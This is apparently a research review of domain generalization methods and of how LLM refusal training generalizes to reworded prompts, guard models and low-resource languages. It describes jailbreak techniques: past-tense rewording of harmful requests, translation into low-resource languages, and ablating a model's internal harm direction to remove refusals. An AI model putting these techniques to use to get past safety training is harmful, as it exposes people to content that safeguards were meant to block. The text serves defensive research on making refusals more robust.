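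Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods under equal conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time leaving out one domain, such as cartoons or sketches, and testing on it. The table gives average accuracy on the domains left out, in percent. The middle column shows what happens if the developer may use validation data from the test domain to choose settings:

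| Method | Colored MNIST, settings from training domains | Colored MNIST, settings from test domain | Seven datasets, settings from training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-risk training | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

IRM's lead on Colored MNIST disappears when settings are chosen without test data. Group DRO had the lowest average of the nine methods across seven datasets, mainly because it scored 33.7 percent on one large dataset where average-risk training scored 41.2 percent. No method beat average-risk training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the datasets and also found no real difference. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that improvement is impossible, and they credit their strong baseline to a larger network, altered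 copies of the training images and careful tuning, which earlier comparisons had often lacked.

More recent results for these older methods are similar, though some newer methods do better. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports average and worst-domain accuracies of 77.9 and 70.0 percent for group DRO, 78.6 and 71.1 for average-risk training, and 79.1 and 72.9 for IRM. On the image dataset PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 81.1 percent for IRM, 83.8 for average-risk training, and up to 87.3 for newer methods. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which used a frozen image model, IRM and average-risk training scored within half a point of each other on three datasets, and the paper's own method scored two to four points higher.

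Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods improve only marginally on average-risk training. That is true of sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6 percent and average-risk training 65.6, but the gap was larger in diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2 and 69.9. No method was best on every test, and the one that did best on several kitchen-video tests came last on motor faults. The comparison didn't include IRM, V-REx or group DRO.

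*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed record. Methods that use environments or groups tend to work when the shortcut is simple and changes a lot, like color in Colored MNIST, and to struggle when many subtle features change together. By that reasoning, attack families are more promising environments than languages, because role play is a fairly distinct feature that a dataset can include in both harmful and harmless requests, while two languages differ in almost everything about the text.

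### Unseen wordings and unseen languages

Refusal training can fail when requests are reworded only slightly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, changed requests like "How do I make this?" to "How did people make this?" With 20 such rewordings per request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1 to 88 percent. Some of that increase comes from having 20 tries, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Putting requests in the future tense worked less well. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included past-tense examples defended it against the attack, so the gap was easy to close once found. Before that, developers had little reason to make past-tense prompts a group. Distributional Adversarial Training is meant to reduce such gaps by generating a wider range of prompts.

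A test on guard models, which label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe, shows how much of a gain can carry over to unseen styles. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models to give the same score to different wordings of an answer. They then tested them on styles that were not in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one rewording changes the label, averaged here over answers that the model first rated as unsafe, ambiguous or safe:

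| Guard model | Ordinary rewordings: before | After | Unseen styles: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 35.9% | 38.5% |

Less than half of the improvement generalized for Llama Guard, and Granite Guardian's average got slightly worse. Both models became more consistent on answers first rated unsafe but less consistent on those first rated safe. Pinneri and Louizos nonetheless conclude that the improvement generalizes.

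Refusals carry over to new languages more readily, though unevenly. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained only in English, and their larger model was still weak in Slovenian. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on 44 languages, not including Zulu, and two of those models then did far better in Zulu than they had in their worst languages before training.

Languages missing from the safety data may still appear in the model's pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the same concern about image benchmarks, where pretrained networks may already contain information about the test domain. A good result in Zulu may therefore depend on the Zulu text in pretraining, and it is weak evidence for how the model would perform in a language that hardly appears there.

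### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

Another strategy makes better use of what the model already represents, without changing the training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto examined whether models that answer harmful requests in low-resource languages fail to detect the harm, or detect it and answer anyway.

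One study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web pages. Ten high-resource languages each made up more than 1 percent of the collection, seven made up between 0.1 and 1 percent, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) made up less than 0.1 percent. The test set for each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in the middle group and 43.9 percent in the low-resource languages.

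To look for signs that a model detects harm, Aziz and colleagues recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They subtracted the average activity for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, using only prompts in the ten high-resource languages. The difference defines a direction, and a prompt's harm score measures how far its activity points that way. Removing this direction cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15 percent in the other two models, so the direction affects the models' behavior.

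The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages that weren't used to find it. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, including in some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. Suppose harmful prompts score about 10 in English and 5 in Swahili, harmless ones score 2 and −1, and the model refuses above 6. The score separates the two kinds in both languages, but the model refuses only in English. In IRM's terms, this harm score is not an invariant feature, because the best threshold changes with the language.

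Aziz and colleagues corrected for this without retraining the model. A small classifier, based on ten directions from the high-resource languages, decides whether a prompt is harmful. If so, the method adds the harm direction to the model's activity, and otherwise it removes the direction. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points:

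| Model | Unchanged | Classifier from high-resource languages only | With 64 examples from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The middle column tests the method on truly held-out languages, where it improves two models and makes the third worse. With 64 examples, half of them harmful, all three improved. On average, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed. The examples do not always have to come from the target language. On Gemma, classifiers given examples from one low-resource language worked about as well in the other five, but on Llama they did much worse in the other five.

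A third of harmful requests still got through, for different reasons in different models. On Gemma, 94 percent of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labeled harmless. On Qwen, 68 percent were prompts that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful but the model answered even with the harm direction added. In an extreme case, Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 84 percent of harmful prompts, but the model refused only 32 percent.

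The study's title overstates these results. The harmful prompts came from attack datasets and the harmless ones from Alpaca's general instructions, so a score that separates them may partly reflect differences in topic and style. Similar classifiers did poorly in Yoruba and Zulu on the harder test by Ifebi and colleagues, which used matched harmless prompts. Google Translate produced the low-resource prompts, and the judge tended to count too many answers as refusals. The researchers themselves conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

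The method also raised refusal rates from 6–16 percent to 60–89 percent on harmful prompts that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Adding the harm direction to every prompt raised them slightly more, but the test had no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how often the model would wrongly refuse those.

Whether reweighting helps in a language depends on why the model fails there. If the model can tell harmful Swahili prompts from harmless ones but its threshold for refusing is too high, giving Swahili refusals more weight in training could plausibly lower it. Training a small classifier on the same examples might work as well, and the classifier is less likely to memorize them because it has few parameters. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same data. If the model can't tell the prompts apart, it first needs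 training on ordinary text in the language.

A developer can find out which case applies by computing harm scores for a few dozen harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones in each language. This also works for a language missing from the refusal data, for which group DRO has no examples to reweight.
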